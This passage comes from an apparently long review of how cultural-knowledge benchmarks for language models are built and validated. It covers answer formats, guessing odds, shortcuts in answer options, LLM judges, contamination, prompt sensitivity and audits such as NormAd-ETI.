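Other questions ask the model to put four events in order or to match four costumes with four states. Hew and colleagues calculate the chance of guessing correctly as 1 in 64 for ordering and 1 in 576 for matching, but both figures are too low for a guesser who understands the task. Four events have only 24 possible orders if the answer must include them all. There are also only 24 ways to match four costumes with four states, and the figure of 576 counts each of these 24 times, once for every order in which the pairs could be written. The real chance is about 4% in both cases, still much lower than 25%.

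Hew and colleagues call this format open-ended, but the model can still see the statements. One false statement about food is that traditional cakes are popular only in Sabah. A model could reject it because of the word "only", without knowing anything about the cakes.

GPT-4o scored 67.9% on the closed form and 38.4% on the open form. By the formula above, blind guessing explains only about 6 to 11 points of the 29.5-point gap. Partial knowledge probably explains much of the rest. In the food question, a model that knows satay isn't from Thailand can eliminate two of the four combinations in the closed form, but in the open form it still has to judge the other three statements correctly.

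Some of the drop comes from formatting rather than from what the models know about Malaysia. MaLLaM Small, a Malaysian model, fell from 61.5% to 19.5%, but recovered to 38.3% when it had to answer in a fixed data format. The same requirement lowered DeepSeek-V3's score from 37.2% to 2.9% because the model didn't follow the format. Benchmark builders who switch to a more demanding format should check how many answers are wrong and how many are only badly formatted.

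### The same questions without options

Researchers have also removed the answer options. Putri and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 100 of their human-written Indonesian questions without options and marked the replies by hand.

The SemEval competition had a track for each format. The best team averaged 59.5% on short answers, and a different team led the multiple-choice track with 94.8%. These averages aren't directly comparable, because the short-answer track covered 31 combinations of place and language, while the multiple-choice questions were all in English and covered 14 places. However, Ousidhoum and colleagues also report how GPT-4.1 did on short answers in English for the same 14 places. (All these figures come from the newly built datasets. The original BLEnD has been public since 2024, and some teams got perfect scores on its Chinese questions, which suggests that their models had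 seen the answers.)

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* has 296 questions, each posed both with and without answer options. A native-speaking linguist graded the open-ended answers to 59 of them.

| Questions and model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian, GPT-4 Turbo | about 90% | 75% |
| SemEval, 14 places in English, GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 59.6% |
| Igbo, GPT-4o mini | 87.0% | 2.3% |
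| Igbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 26.0% |

Scores fall every time, but the size of the drop depends heavily on how the researchers marked the open answers. The Indonesian drop is the easiest to interpret, because people read the replies. Blind guessing would explain only about three of the 15 points. Most wrong answers were too general and not specific to Indonesia. For example, GPT-4 Turbo could pick out the song that Indonesians must sing during the moment of silence at a flag ceremony, but couldn't name it unaided. With only 100 questions, the 75% could be off by about eight points either way.

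The Igbo scores with and without answer options come from two different tasks. Without options, a model had to explain the cultural reasoning in two to four sentences, and the table includes only answers that got full marks for accuracy. At least one published question also depends on its options, since it asks "which of the following criteria" defines a good death. The scores without options are so low that the models very likely lack the knowledge, but they don't show that 85 points of GPT-4o mini's 87% with options came from guesswork.

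Picking the right answer from a list can reflect partial knowledge, much as people can recognize a song they can't name. A model that can identify the title of an Indonesian song only from a list has some information about the song, but not enough to answer a user who asks what it's called.

None of these models is current, but *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares the two formats on questions about the news and includes some newer models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 11 points higher on multiple choice, and GPT-4o mini scored 21 points higher. The gap seems to shrink as models improve, but GPT-5's was still 32 points in Arabic. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) reports a gap of about 40 points on questions about images from African cultures.

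### Clues in the options

A model can sometimes do better than chance without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gave three leading models only the options from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks.

A model that sees only the answer options can score high with or without using a shortcut. Suppose the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is probably about recycling, and answer that question. Balepur and colleagues therefore also had the models guess the question, and counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models chose the right option but guessed the wrong question. For TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions, this reduced the share of suspect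 items from 83% to 6%.

None of the 12 benchmarks was cultural, but a builder could run the same check on a cultural benchmark. The Igbo questions show why it would be useful. One concerns a proverb about sharing resources first within the extended family and then within the nuclear family. In a distractor based on Western individualism, people must instead divide resources "strictly" into equal portions to promote "absolute egalitarianism". That doesn't sound much like a proverb from any culture, so a model could reject it on style alone. Wording like this may help explain why Llama 3.3 70B got 99% of the English multiple-choice questions right, though no more than 4.5% of its open answers were fully correct.

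The order of the options matters too. Shuffling them made four of the eight models do significantly worse. A builder can reduce this problem by asking each question several times with the options in different orders.

True/false questions have a similar weakness, since a model that tends to say "true" gets half of a balanced set right. If the questions are scored in pairs and a model has to judge both correctly, guessing yields 25% instead of 50%. *Macaron* reports substantially lower accuracy under paired scoring.

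Using a model to write more tempting distractors can introduce errors, as it did in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of questions with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer from 10% to 22%. One question asks how much an atomic number changes, and the gold answer is "zero", but a model added "does not change" as a wrong option. Models score lower on MMLU-Pro partly because some questions have more than one correct answer but accept only one.

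### Distractors from other countries

BLEnD's distractors give away the answer in another way. On its question about an American family holiday, a model can choose Thanksgiving over Chuseok just by knowing that Chuseok is Korean.

The options-only check wouldn't detect this, because the clue is the country's name in the question. A builder could instead show a model only the country and the options. If the model still chooses Thanksgiving, the item mainly tests whether it can match holidays to countries. That is a kind of cultural knowledge, but much shallower than what the question seems to test.

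The problem is more likely with dishes, festivals and sports than with times of day. "18:00" and "21:00" don't give away a country, so a question about when people have dinner can safely use other countries' answers.

The SemEval organizers also took their options from different countries. On questions about Morocco in English, GPT-4.1 scored 84.9% with options and 43.4% without them. The model may have recognized Moroccan answers that it wouldn't have produced itself, although strict marking of the short answers probably contributed to the gap.

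### Marking short answers

Guessing rarely works when a question has no answer options. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) measures how often a model gives the same answer in different languages. The agreement expected by chance was about 25% with options and below 1% without them.

Deciding which replies to accept is difficult. Ousidhoum and colleagues used exact matching, which accepts a reply only if it is identical to a stored answer. They first removed unimportant differences, for example by dropping accents in French and reducing Arabic words to their basic forms. But a valid answer is still marked wrong if nobody listed it. When one team had people check its system's Persian answers by hand, the checkers scored the system 18 points higher than the marking program did.

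Exact matching probably lowers GPT-4.1's score less in English than in Persian, because English word endings vary much less. If the loss were as large in English, it would account for more than half of the 33-point gap between the two SemEval formats.

The organizers deliberately avoided scoring answers with a program that compares meanings instead of words. Such a program might accept "bread" or "cake" where the gold answer is "croissant", because the meanings are close. But a question about what people eat for breakfast may be meant to test exactly that difference.

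A builder who uses exact matching could have local people review the most common rejected replies and add the valid ones to the list of accepted answers. The review would need to include replies from every model in the comparison. Otherwise, the models whose replies were checked would gain an advantage.

### Looking up names in free text

*MAKIEval* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses no gold answers. It asks a model for a text of about 50 words on a topic such as a person from Turkey having dinner, and repeats each request 500 times. GPT-4o mini then picks out the foods, and a program looks them up in Wikidata, a public database that gives each thing a unique number and lists its names in many languages. "Kung Pao chicken" and its Chinese name lead to the same number, so the texts don't need to be translated.

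Some names are ambiguous. "Lemon" is a fruit but also a film, so the program follows links such as "subclass of" until it finds an entry that belongs under food. It then calculates four scores:

- **Granularity** is the average level of detail. "Kung Pao chicken" scores higher than "stir-fry".
- **Diversity** is the number of different things that the texts mention.
- **Specificity** is the share of those things that Wikidata links to the country in the request.
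- **Consensus** compares two languages. It is the number of things mentioned in both, divided by the number mentioned in either.

Open-ended generation can reveal habits that a quiz would miss, because a model that can name only one American novel would still answer a quiz question about that novel correctly. For books and the United States, Zhao and colleagues found a case in which *To Kill a Mockingbird* appeared in 499 of 500 generated English texts.

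However, none of the four scores checks whether the text is true. A story in which a Turkish family has baklava as its main course scores as well as an accurate one. A model can raise its specificity score by having every Japanese character eat sushi, and it loses specificity if a Korean character eats pizza, even though many Koreans do.

The program also can't count a dish that is missing from Wikidata, and these gaps are likely to be largest for the cultures least written about. Zhao and colleagues left out Hausa and Yoruba because open models often wrote texts in these languages that were unrelated to the request. They also limit the method to concrete things such as food, books and clothing, so it can't assess values.

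### Language models as judges

Checking whether a longer text is accurate requires reading it, and benchmark builders increasingly use a language model for this. However, the model may lack the cultural knowledge needed to judge the text.

*JuICE* (2026) tests this with 1,050 replies about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Native speakers and two models marked errors, and the dataset includes only the 7,470 errors that the human checkers confirmed. One reply describes jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

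The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the confirmed errors, and 46% of the passages it flagged were confirmed errors. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had found without a model's help. The judges were worst at noticing when a reply left out something essential, and even the six strongest caught only 19% to 31% of these omissions. Checking each claim against Wikipedia had an F-score of 0.20, compared with 0.51 for Gemini.

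The human annotators also missed many errors. They found an average of 2.26 per reply, while the final dataset has about seven, so they must have accepted many only after a model pointed them out. For a small benchmark, having a model suggest errors and local people confirm them may work better than relying on either alone.

The Igbo study compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's marks with the linguist's. They agreed closely on language quality (weighted kappa 0.83) but hardly at all on whether the cultural content was accurate (0.11). Gemini's marks were too high. It had given fully correct answers to only 26% of the same questions itself, so it isn't surprising that it missed other models' mistakes. With only one human marker, though, some of the disagreement may reflect that person's standards. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages*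 (2026) likewise treats knowing a language and knowing a culture as different abilities that researchers should test separately.

Judges can also be too harsh. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers gave teaching material in ten African languages higher marks than GPT-5.2 did on most measures. A builder therefore can't correct a judge's scores by subtracting a fixed amount, and has to compare them with local people's marks in each language.

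Judging an answer is easier if the judge has a gold answer to compare it with, as GPT-4o did in the Culture Cartography study. Recognizing that two phrases mean the same thing takes much less cultural knowledge than noticing that jasmine is out of place. For long answers, a rubric written by local experts, like those in IndQA, can supply some of the knowledge that the judge lacks.

### Scoring the whole spread of opinion

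A gold answer makes less sense when people in a country disagree and a model should know about that disagreement. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks models to estimate what percentage of people chose each answer to a survey question. The benchmark has 10,360 pairs, each with the same question and country but two different years.

One question asks whether army rule is a good way to govern. In Bangladesh, the answers changed a great deal:

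| Answer | 1996 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% |

"Very bad" is the most common answer in both years, so a test with a single gold answer would miss the change. The most common answer stayed the same in 68.2% of the pairs in which opinion shifted.

To measure the difference between two sets of percentages, Saha and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. It depends on how many people would have to change their answer and how far along the scale they would have to move. For Bangladesh, the calculation starts with running totals from the top of the table, which are 1.0, 6.8 and 29.9 for 1996 and 13.1, 39.0 and 61.2 for 2018. (The last total is always 100.) The distance is the average difference between them:

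(12.1 + 32.2 + 31.3) ÷ 3 = 25.2 points, or about 0.25

The distance would be 0 if nothing had changed and 1 if everyone had moved from one end of the scale to the other. Saha and colleagues use the same formula to compare a model's estimate with the survey, and count the estimate as accurate if the distance is at most 0.10.

A model gains little by giving every answer an equal share. Where opinion was stable, such an estimate was accurate for both years in only 8% to 11% of pairs. But a model can do well without knowing how opinion changed. When the researchers reused a model's estimate for an unspecified year, it was accurate for both years in 64% to 88% of stable pairs, better than the models' estimates for the specific years. For the largest shifts, the reused estimate was never accurate for both years. GPT-5.4, the best of the six models on these pairs, was accurate for both in 19.5%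 of them when given the years.

Models might also score well by giving answers that are common everywhere, for instance that family is important. A builder could check this by scoring the average answer across all countries as if it were a model's estimate. Only a model that scores better than this average has shown knowledge of the particular country.

Scoring the spread of answers requires far more respondents than most cultural benchmarks have. Saha and colleagues required at least 500 for each question, country and survey round. If 60% of a country holds some view, a random sample of 500 people will typically be off by about two percentage points, and a sample of five, the usual number in BLEnD, by about 22. Answers about snacks also have no natural order, so a builder would need a different measure of distance, such as half the sum of the absolute differences in each answer's share.

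## Checking whether a finished benchmark measures what it claims

A benchmark with a sensible answer format and a fair scoring rule can still give misleading scores, for example because its gold answers are wrong or because a model saw them in training. Builders often don't check for such problems. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 35.2% compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject, 32.4% gave human scores for comparison, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Outsiders therefore do much of the checking, often after people have started quoting the scores.

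### Wrong and unsuitable items

The most direct check is to have people read a sample of the items. *Evaluating the Quality of Benchmark Datasets for Low-Resource Languages* (Umutlu, Cengiz et al., 2025) did this for 17 Turkish datasets. Three people judged 100 random items from each dataset on six criteria, including whether the gold answer was correct, whether the Turkish was grammatical and whether the content fitted Turkish cultural common sense. Only five of the datasets passed, which required at least 90% of the sampled items to meet each criterion.

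A dataset can fail this rule even if more than 90% of its items meet each criterion. If 92% do, a sample of 100 will still fall below 90% on a given criterion about 18% of the time. With six criteria that vary independently, the sample will fall below 90% on at least one about 69% of the time. Failing the audit therefore doesn't mean that a dataset is badly flawed, although two of the audited datasets fell below 90% on all six criteria.

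Most of the 17 datasets test general skills such as reading comprehension, so the audit assesses cultural fit mainly through its common-sense criterion, which covers conflicts with life in Turkey, such as foreign laws or measurements in gallons. MMLU-Pro-TR, a translated set of academic questions, passed every criterion, presumably because physics problems rarely conflict with local customs.

Umutlu and colleagues also had three language models judge the same items. On every criterion except technical terms, the models matched the human majority less than 80% of the time on average, and cultural common sense was one of the two criteria with the lowest agreement. The models dated from 2024 and included GPT-4o. Newer ones may do better, but a benchmark builder would have to test that before replacing the human readers.

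Ingimundarson and colleagues sorted Icelandic benchmark items into valid, flawed and severely flawed. Two Icelandic leaderboards use different translations of ARC, an English test of school science. In one translation, 20% of the sampled items were valid and 37% were severely flawed. In the other, which is better adapted to Icelandic, 55% were valid and 7% were severely flawed. A model could score differently on the two versions because of the translation alone.

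Checking items by reading them is imprecise. Agreement among the three Icelandic raters ranged from 0.22 to 0.74 depending on the dataset, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The lowest figure is less worrying than it seems, because the raters agreed that every item in that sample was flawed and disagreed only about how badly. The "severely flawed" label also covers both wrong answers and very poor translations, though a model may still work out what a poor translation means.

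*Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that some cultural benchmarks presented sweeping generalizations about a population as objectively correct answers. This is worse than an ordinary mistake in the answer key, because a model gains points by repeating the stereotype. Comparing the item with its source won't catch the problem if the source contains the same stereotype, so someone from the group has to judge whether the answer is fair.

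### When members of the culture disagree

A builder can put the same questions to a second group of local people and see whether the gold answers stay the same. An answer that changes depends more on who happened to take part than on the country. If 60% of a country would give one answer and 40% another, two random panels of five people will reach the same majority only 57% of the time. With a split of 80 to 20, the figure rises to 89%.

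In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi and colleagues object to treating the majority's answer as the truth and the rest as noise. They draw on anthropologists who see disagreement as a basic feature of cultural life, and they want benchmark builders to record which items people dispute and why, and to let communities decide which disputes matter.

This seems right but incomplete, because annotators disagree for different reasons, which call for different treatment. Suppose three of five Chinese annotators say that tofu pudding is sweet, and the two who say it is salty come from the north. The question is too broad, and asking about each region separately would resolve the disagreement. If an annotator has misread the question, keeping her answer as an alternative perspective adds an error. If neighbours in the same town disagree about how much money to give at a wedding, the builder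 can accept several answers or score a model against the full distribution of answers.

An agreement statistic can't distinguish these cases. A builder needs to know where each annotator comes from and, ideally, to have them explain their answer in a sentence.

Many builders delete disputed items, as BLEnD's builders did with multiple-choice questions on which no two annotators agreed. That makes the remaining scores easier to interpret, but it limits the benchmark to the parts of a culture that annotators agree on. If most of the deleted questions concern family life, a high score is weak evidence that a model knows about family life in that culture. Builders could at least publish the number of deleted items for each topic.

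### Contamination

Zahra and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report that most of the question-and-answer texts from CharXiv Reasoning, a test about scientific charts, appeared in the training data. A high score on a test contaminated in this way may come from memorization.

Developers can search their training data for exact copies of test items, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, or for long runs of shared words. Outsiders usually can't, because they don't have the data. Translated benchmarks are harder to check, because a model may know an answer from the English version, which a search for the translated wording wouldn't find. Umutlu and colleagues note that earlier research had found contamination in some of the benchmarks they examined in Turkish.

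It matters whether a model was trained on a cultural benchmark's test items or only on their sources. A model trained on an Indonesian's blog post about *salam tempel*, an Eid custom, has learned about it much as a person might and deserves credit for a correct answer, although the item won't help a benchmark builder find gaps in the model's knowledge. A model that memorized the test item may be unable to answer any other question about Eid. Asking a different question about the custom, such as who receives the envelopes, would help distinguish the two cases.

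Known errors in a benchmark can also help show whether a model has seen it. BLEnD accepts sweeping as a weekend family activity in Northern Nigeria because its Hausa question was mistranslated. Few people would give that answer to the English question, so a model that does has quite possibly seen BLEnD. A dozen such answers would be hard to explain otherwise, though one alone proves little.

Writing new questions helps only until they are published. Builders can keep a test private, as Branco and colleagues do by sharing Tuguesice-PT only on request, but this makes outside checks harder. Ingimundarson and colleagues had to leave one Icelandic knowledge test out of their audit because the multiple-choice version that the leaderboard uses was unpublished.

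A test can also be narrow even if the model has never seen its questions. Zahra and colleagues cite research on Global MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, in which 84.9% of the questions that require geographic knowledge focus on North America or Europe.

### Rewording the question

If a score reflects something stable about a model, trivial changes to the prompt shouldn't affect it much. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this by giving five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions about values and opinions. They reversed the order of the options or changed whether the model replied with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of these changes often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data. A researcher could therefore mistake an effect of option order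 for a model's leaning towards one country's values.

Khan and colleagues also retested a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o again showed preferences when it had to choose between countries, but when given a "no preference" option, it picked that option for every pair of the 11 countries. Khan and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-4o values the lives equally when the question allows a neutral answer. That goes a little too far, since a model might also pick the neutral option because the subject is sensitive. But the result does show that the ranking of countries depends on the form of the question.

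They also found that alignment on a few values poorly predicts alignment on the rest. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism, then regrouped them using fewer. Groups based on only one or two dimensions matched the six-dimension groups little better than chance, both for human data and for models' answers. So a test of individualism alone can't support a claim about a model's cultural values in general.

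*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* turns the instability of models' answers into a ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across wordings) ÷ spread between models

Suppose a model's answers to a question vary by 0.5 points between runs and by 1 point between wordings, while the average answers of different models vary by 1.2 points. The ratio of noise to differences between models is (0.5 + 1) / 1.2 = 1.25. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences the question is supposed to reveal. But the ratio also depends on which models the researchers include. Adding several that agree with one another could raise it without making any model's answers less stable.

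Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative also moved one model, Mistral-7B, by up to 2.4 units on a two-dimensional map of national values, comparable to the distance between some countries. The wording of single questions matters too. The researchers first asked about "the role of God", partly because one model refused to answer the survey's own question about how important God is. When they switched to the survey's wording, the median noise ratio for that question fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

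Both studies concern values, on which a model may have no settled answer. Answers about breakfast or public holidays are probably more stable, and a builder can easily check this by asking each question in several wordings and counting how often the mark changes. But stable answers aren't necessarily valid, because a model could give the same stereotype every time.

### Comparing the benchmark with other tests

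Two tests of the same thing should rank models in a similar order, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should also agree less closely with tests of other things, which is called discriminant validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using results from 53 models.

Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ, a test of social bias, resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. In a sample question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

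A benchmark's format can also matter more than its subject. Desai and colleagues found that, among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer and scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

The study by Desai and colleagues bears on culture only indirectly, because it excluded benchmarks that weren't in English or Latin characters and dropped CIVICS, a collection of statements on culturally sensitive issues, on which the best model scored barely higher than the median one. Their method would still suit cultural benchmarks well. Suppose a researcher ranks 50 models separately on the Indonesian and Nigerian questions in both BLEnD and CulturalBench. If BLEnD measures knowledge of Indonesia in particular, the ranking on its Indonesian questions should resemble CulturalBench's Indonesian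 ranking more than BLEnD's own Nigerian ranking. The opposite result would suggest that BLEnD's scores mostly reflect general ability and skill with its format.

Desai and colleagues found the opposite for bias, where rankings on gender and race within one benchmark were more alike than rankings on gender across benchmarks. A cultural version of the study would need larger tests, because CulturalBench has fewer than 30 questions on either country.

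### NormAd-ETI and its three-way answer

*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* examines one cultural benchmark, NormAd-ETI, in much more detail. The benchmark has 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. A model reads a story and decides whether someone's behaviour is acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "neither". Each story comes with either a specific rule of etiquette, a country's name together with a general value, or only a country's name.

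The gold answer is "neither" for 797 of the stories. The benchmark's builders made these items by pairing a story with a rule from a different group of cultures, so that the rule doesn't apply to the story. In one example, a guest greets her host and thanks her before leaving, while the rule is about dressing neatly. A careful reader who sees the rule can tell that it's irrelevant. But in the country-only version, the reader sees only the story and "Peru", and the gold answer is still "neither", so someone who answers that thanking one's host is acceptable gets the item wrong.

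The three-way answer therefore combines two decisions: whether a norm applies to the story (applicability) and whether the behaviour follows it (conformity). The auditors tested seven models on each decision separately. For applicability, they asked only whether the norm was relevant. For conformity, they used the 1,818 stories with a relevant norm and allowed only "yes" or "no" as answers.

They scored both with Youden's J:

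J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

For applicability, sensitivity is the share of irrelevant rules that the model recognizes as irrelevant, and specificity is the share of relevant rules that it recognizes as relevant. A model with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80% has a J of 0.7 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.5. J is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing. A model can't get a high J by always giving the more common answer, as it can with plain accuracy. A model that called every rule relevant would be right 69.5% of the time here, but its J would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

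| Context shown | Accuracy on the original question | Mean J, applicability | Mean J, conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific rule | 78.4% | 0.629 | 0.876 |
| Country and general value | 61.2% | 0.237 | 0.679 |
| Country only | 54.6% | 0.045 | 0.534 |

The 0.045 is unsurprising, since nobody can judge the relevance of a rule they haven't seen. The effect on the benchmark's own score is more useful. Accuracy falls by 23.8 points between the top row and the bottom one. Judging by the results for each gold answer, about 13 of those points come from the "neither" items, 9 from unacceptable behaviour that models no longer identify, and 2 from acceptable behaviour. So more than half of what looks like missing cultural knowledge comes from questions that lack the information needed to answer them.

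Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.3% overall when given only a country's name. It got every "neither" item wrong and about 94% of the others right.

The loss in conformity may well reflect missing knowledge, but the remaining 0.534 doesn't necessarily reflect knowledge of particular countries, because general good manners would be enough to judge many of the stories. Every prompt in the audit gave the model some context, so the results don't show how well it would do with only the story. The benchmark has no human score for the country-only version, and the auditors didn't have people label the stories again.

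Better instructions solved only part of the problem. Explaining what "neither" means raised models' accuracy on "neither" items by 33 percentage points when they saw the rule, but by only 12 when they saw just the country. It also lowered their accuracy on the other items, by 13 and 6 points respectively. Adding a vague clause that explained nothing raised accuracy on "neither" items from 47% to 66% when the rule was visible, so some of the improvement came from models choosing "neither" more readily.

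Asking two separate questions worked well for the two strongest models, but not for the five small ones. A rule about thanking the host is equally relevant whether or not the guest thanks her. When the small models could see the rule, they labelled it irrelevant 38 percentage points more often, on average, if the character had broken it than if the character had followed it. Their answers about relevance were partly judgments of the behaviour. The auditors recommend publishing this gap alongside the two scores.

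### Four framings and six faults

AlKhamissi and colleagues distinguish four ways that benchmark builders frame culture. Some treat it as knowledge, as in questions about food and holidays, and others as preference, meaning shared values and moral attitudes. Culture can also be what they call dynamics, which people act out in particular situations through conversation, stories and emotion. The fourth framing is bias, where a benchmark tests whether a model repeats stereotypes about a group.

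They also describe six faults, with examples from existing benchmarks:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Material from online platforms with unrepresentative users | Social Chemistry 101 reflects the biases of Reddit |
| Countries treated as cultures | SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label |
| A few annotators standing for a whole group | LLM-GLOBE rarely reports who its annotators were |
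| Moral questions reduced to survey scales | Moral Bench treats ethics as a matter of consensus scores |
| Assumed consensus | NormAd uses majority votes as the truth |
| Missing context | BBQ asks about stereotypes without their social history |

Their audit needs checking too. They picked the benchmarks by hand, arguing that this let them study each one in depth. Several, including BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, are general tests of social bias. They say they examined 20 benchmarks, but their table lists 21. One of these, CoCo-LM, appears not to be a benchmark, though they give it as an example of culture as dynamics. The paper they cite for it, *COCO-LM* (2021), describes a method of training language models on corrupted text.

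Some of AlKhamissi and colleagues' individual verdicts are also doubtful. In their table, they don't mark NormAd for treating countries as cultures, although NormAd sorts its stories by country. They mark BLEnD for platform bias, which they associate with material from Reddit, X and Wikipedia, although BLEnD's builders got their answers directly from people. They also criticize BBQ in the text for lacking context but don't mark it for this in the table. The table therefore isn't reliable evidence of how common each fault is. The objections don't depend on these counts, and the one about countries affects nearly every benchmark that reports a score for each country.

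### Countries as cultures

AlKhamissi and colleagues cite anthropologists who argue that nations are political creations, shaped by colonization and migration, and that their borders don't enclose uniform cultures. Language is no more reliable as a label for culture. LLM-GLOBE, for example, uses Arabic to represent "Middle Eastern culture", which leaves out Arabic speakers who live elsewhere.

The Indian study by Madhusudan and colleagues supports the objection. Even among the 132 questions with an agreed answer in each region, 80 had no single gold answer that would have been right in every region. The questions were about everyday life, which is likely to vary a lot by region. A national answer makes more sense for public holidays and school systems, which are more often the same across a country.

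There is also a practical argument for using countries. A person planning a trip may tell a chatbot only that they are going to India, and the chatbot has to give a useful answer. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that a benchmark can include the nation as one layer, alongside local, religious and diaspora communities.

Benchmark builders can find answers that don't hold across a whole country by recording each annotator's region, religion and first language, then comparing answers between groups. If Tamil and Punjabi annotators consistently disagree about a wedding custom, the item should name the group rather than just the country. The comparison requires several people from each group, so BLEnD's usual five annotators per country are too few. Using five from each of five regions, as in the Indian study, would mean collecting five times as many answers.

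## Whether knowledge scores predict culturally appropriate behaviour

A benchmark can have correct gold answers for the right groups and still poorly predict how a model will treat people from those groups. Benchmark builders have practical reasons for asking factual questions, but people often ask chatbots for advice or a draft email. Whether a high factual score predicts good behaviour in such tasks depends partly on what one thinks culture is and partly on evidence that researchers have only begun to collect.

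### Culture as something people do

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, argue that people create culture as they interact, so a list of facts can't capture it. Their example is an exchange between two Latina students from rival gangs at an American high school. Lupe asks in Spanish what Patricia is looking at, and Patricia tells Lupe not to speak Spanish to her because Lupe's Spanish isn't good enough. Lupe is using Spanish to present herself as Mexican, and Patricia disputes her right to do so. Knowing that Spanish matters to many Mexican Americans explains only a small part of the exchange.

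Zhou and colleagues' strongest claim is that systems that collect statements from the web, as CANDLE and CultureBank do, can learn only stereotypes. In their example, a person who says "pop" for a fizzy drink may come from the American Midwest. Other people notice the habit and begin to remark that Midwesterners say "pop". A program that searches the web finds these remarks, so it learns what the writers believe about Midwesterners, and only indirectly how Midwesterners speak. Such beliefs can also become outdated. People still describe Pittsburghers in terms that once fitted an industrial working class, although many residents now work in healthcare or universities.

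"Stereotype" is a technical term here for a feature that people talk about, and such a feature can be true. The argument shows that the collected statements are second-hand, a weaker conclusion than the word usually implies, and Zhou and colleagues accept that the datasets are useful. The argument also applies less to BLEnD, whose answers came from local people, though a question about "your country" still asks for a generalization. A benchmark builder could partly avoid the problem by asking people what they ate yesterday instead of what their compatriots usually eat.

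Zhou and colleagues think much of this research would do better to aim for localization, which means adapting a particular product to particular users. A developer then has to say what the product is for, who will use it and how it should behave. For a health chatbot, users' understanding of medicine may matter more than their nationality. A recipe app can safely suggest local ingredients, but a health chatbot may offend patients if it adjusts its advice to their presumed culture.

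This makes the behaviour specific, so it is easier to test whether knowledge predicts it. But a result for a recipe app may not hold for a health chatbot, and a company that releases one model for every purpose still has to decide which uses to test.

### Culture in ordinary tasks

In *Culture is Everywhere*, Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025) object to treating culture as a separate subject. In Korea, an email to a superior often begins with a remark about the season or the weather. An email-writing test designed in English wouldn't check for this, and nobody would think of it as a cultural test. They also cite a finding that 28% of MMLU, a general test, requires culturally sensitive knowledge.

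Ratings can also depend on the rater's culture. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. If people in Tokyo and Chicago rate the same chatbot, the difference between their average ratings may come more from how they use the scale than from the chatbot.

These are good examples, but Oh and colleagues don't measure how often models get them wrong. Many of the behaviours they describe also depend on knowledge, since a model has to know about the Korean greeting to write one. But the user doesn't mention the convention, so the model also has to recognize that it applies.

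They also cite research on gender bias, in which simple tests didn't predict how biased models were when they wrote bedtime stories or English lessons, and the results for these realistic tasks didn't predict one another either. If the same is true of cultural behaviour, replacing a quiz with one realistic task won't show how a model behaves in other tasks.

### What knowledge tests still find

Defenders of knowledge tests can point out that models still lack much everyday knowledge. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* tested 30 open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on quiz questions. All of them correctly answered a question about the diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, in India, but only four correctly answered one about what is on the pin a merchant gives Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*. Ministral-8B scored 27 percentage points lower on music than on history. On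 3,300 questions that were the same in six European languages, the models averaged 51% in English and French and 45% in Dutch.

Five French speakers did better than the models on six topics, but the comparison favours the people because the researchers chose the topics on which the models scored lowest. The scoring method may also have put some models at a disadvantage. It compared the probabilities of the answer options without the usual chat format, and Qwen3.5-27B scored lower than the much smaller Aya-8B in every language. The gaps are real enough to justify testing for them, but they may be smaller in the strongest models of late 2026.

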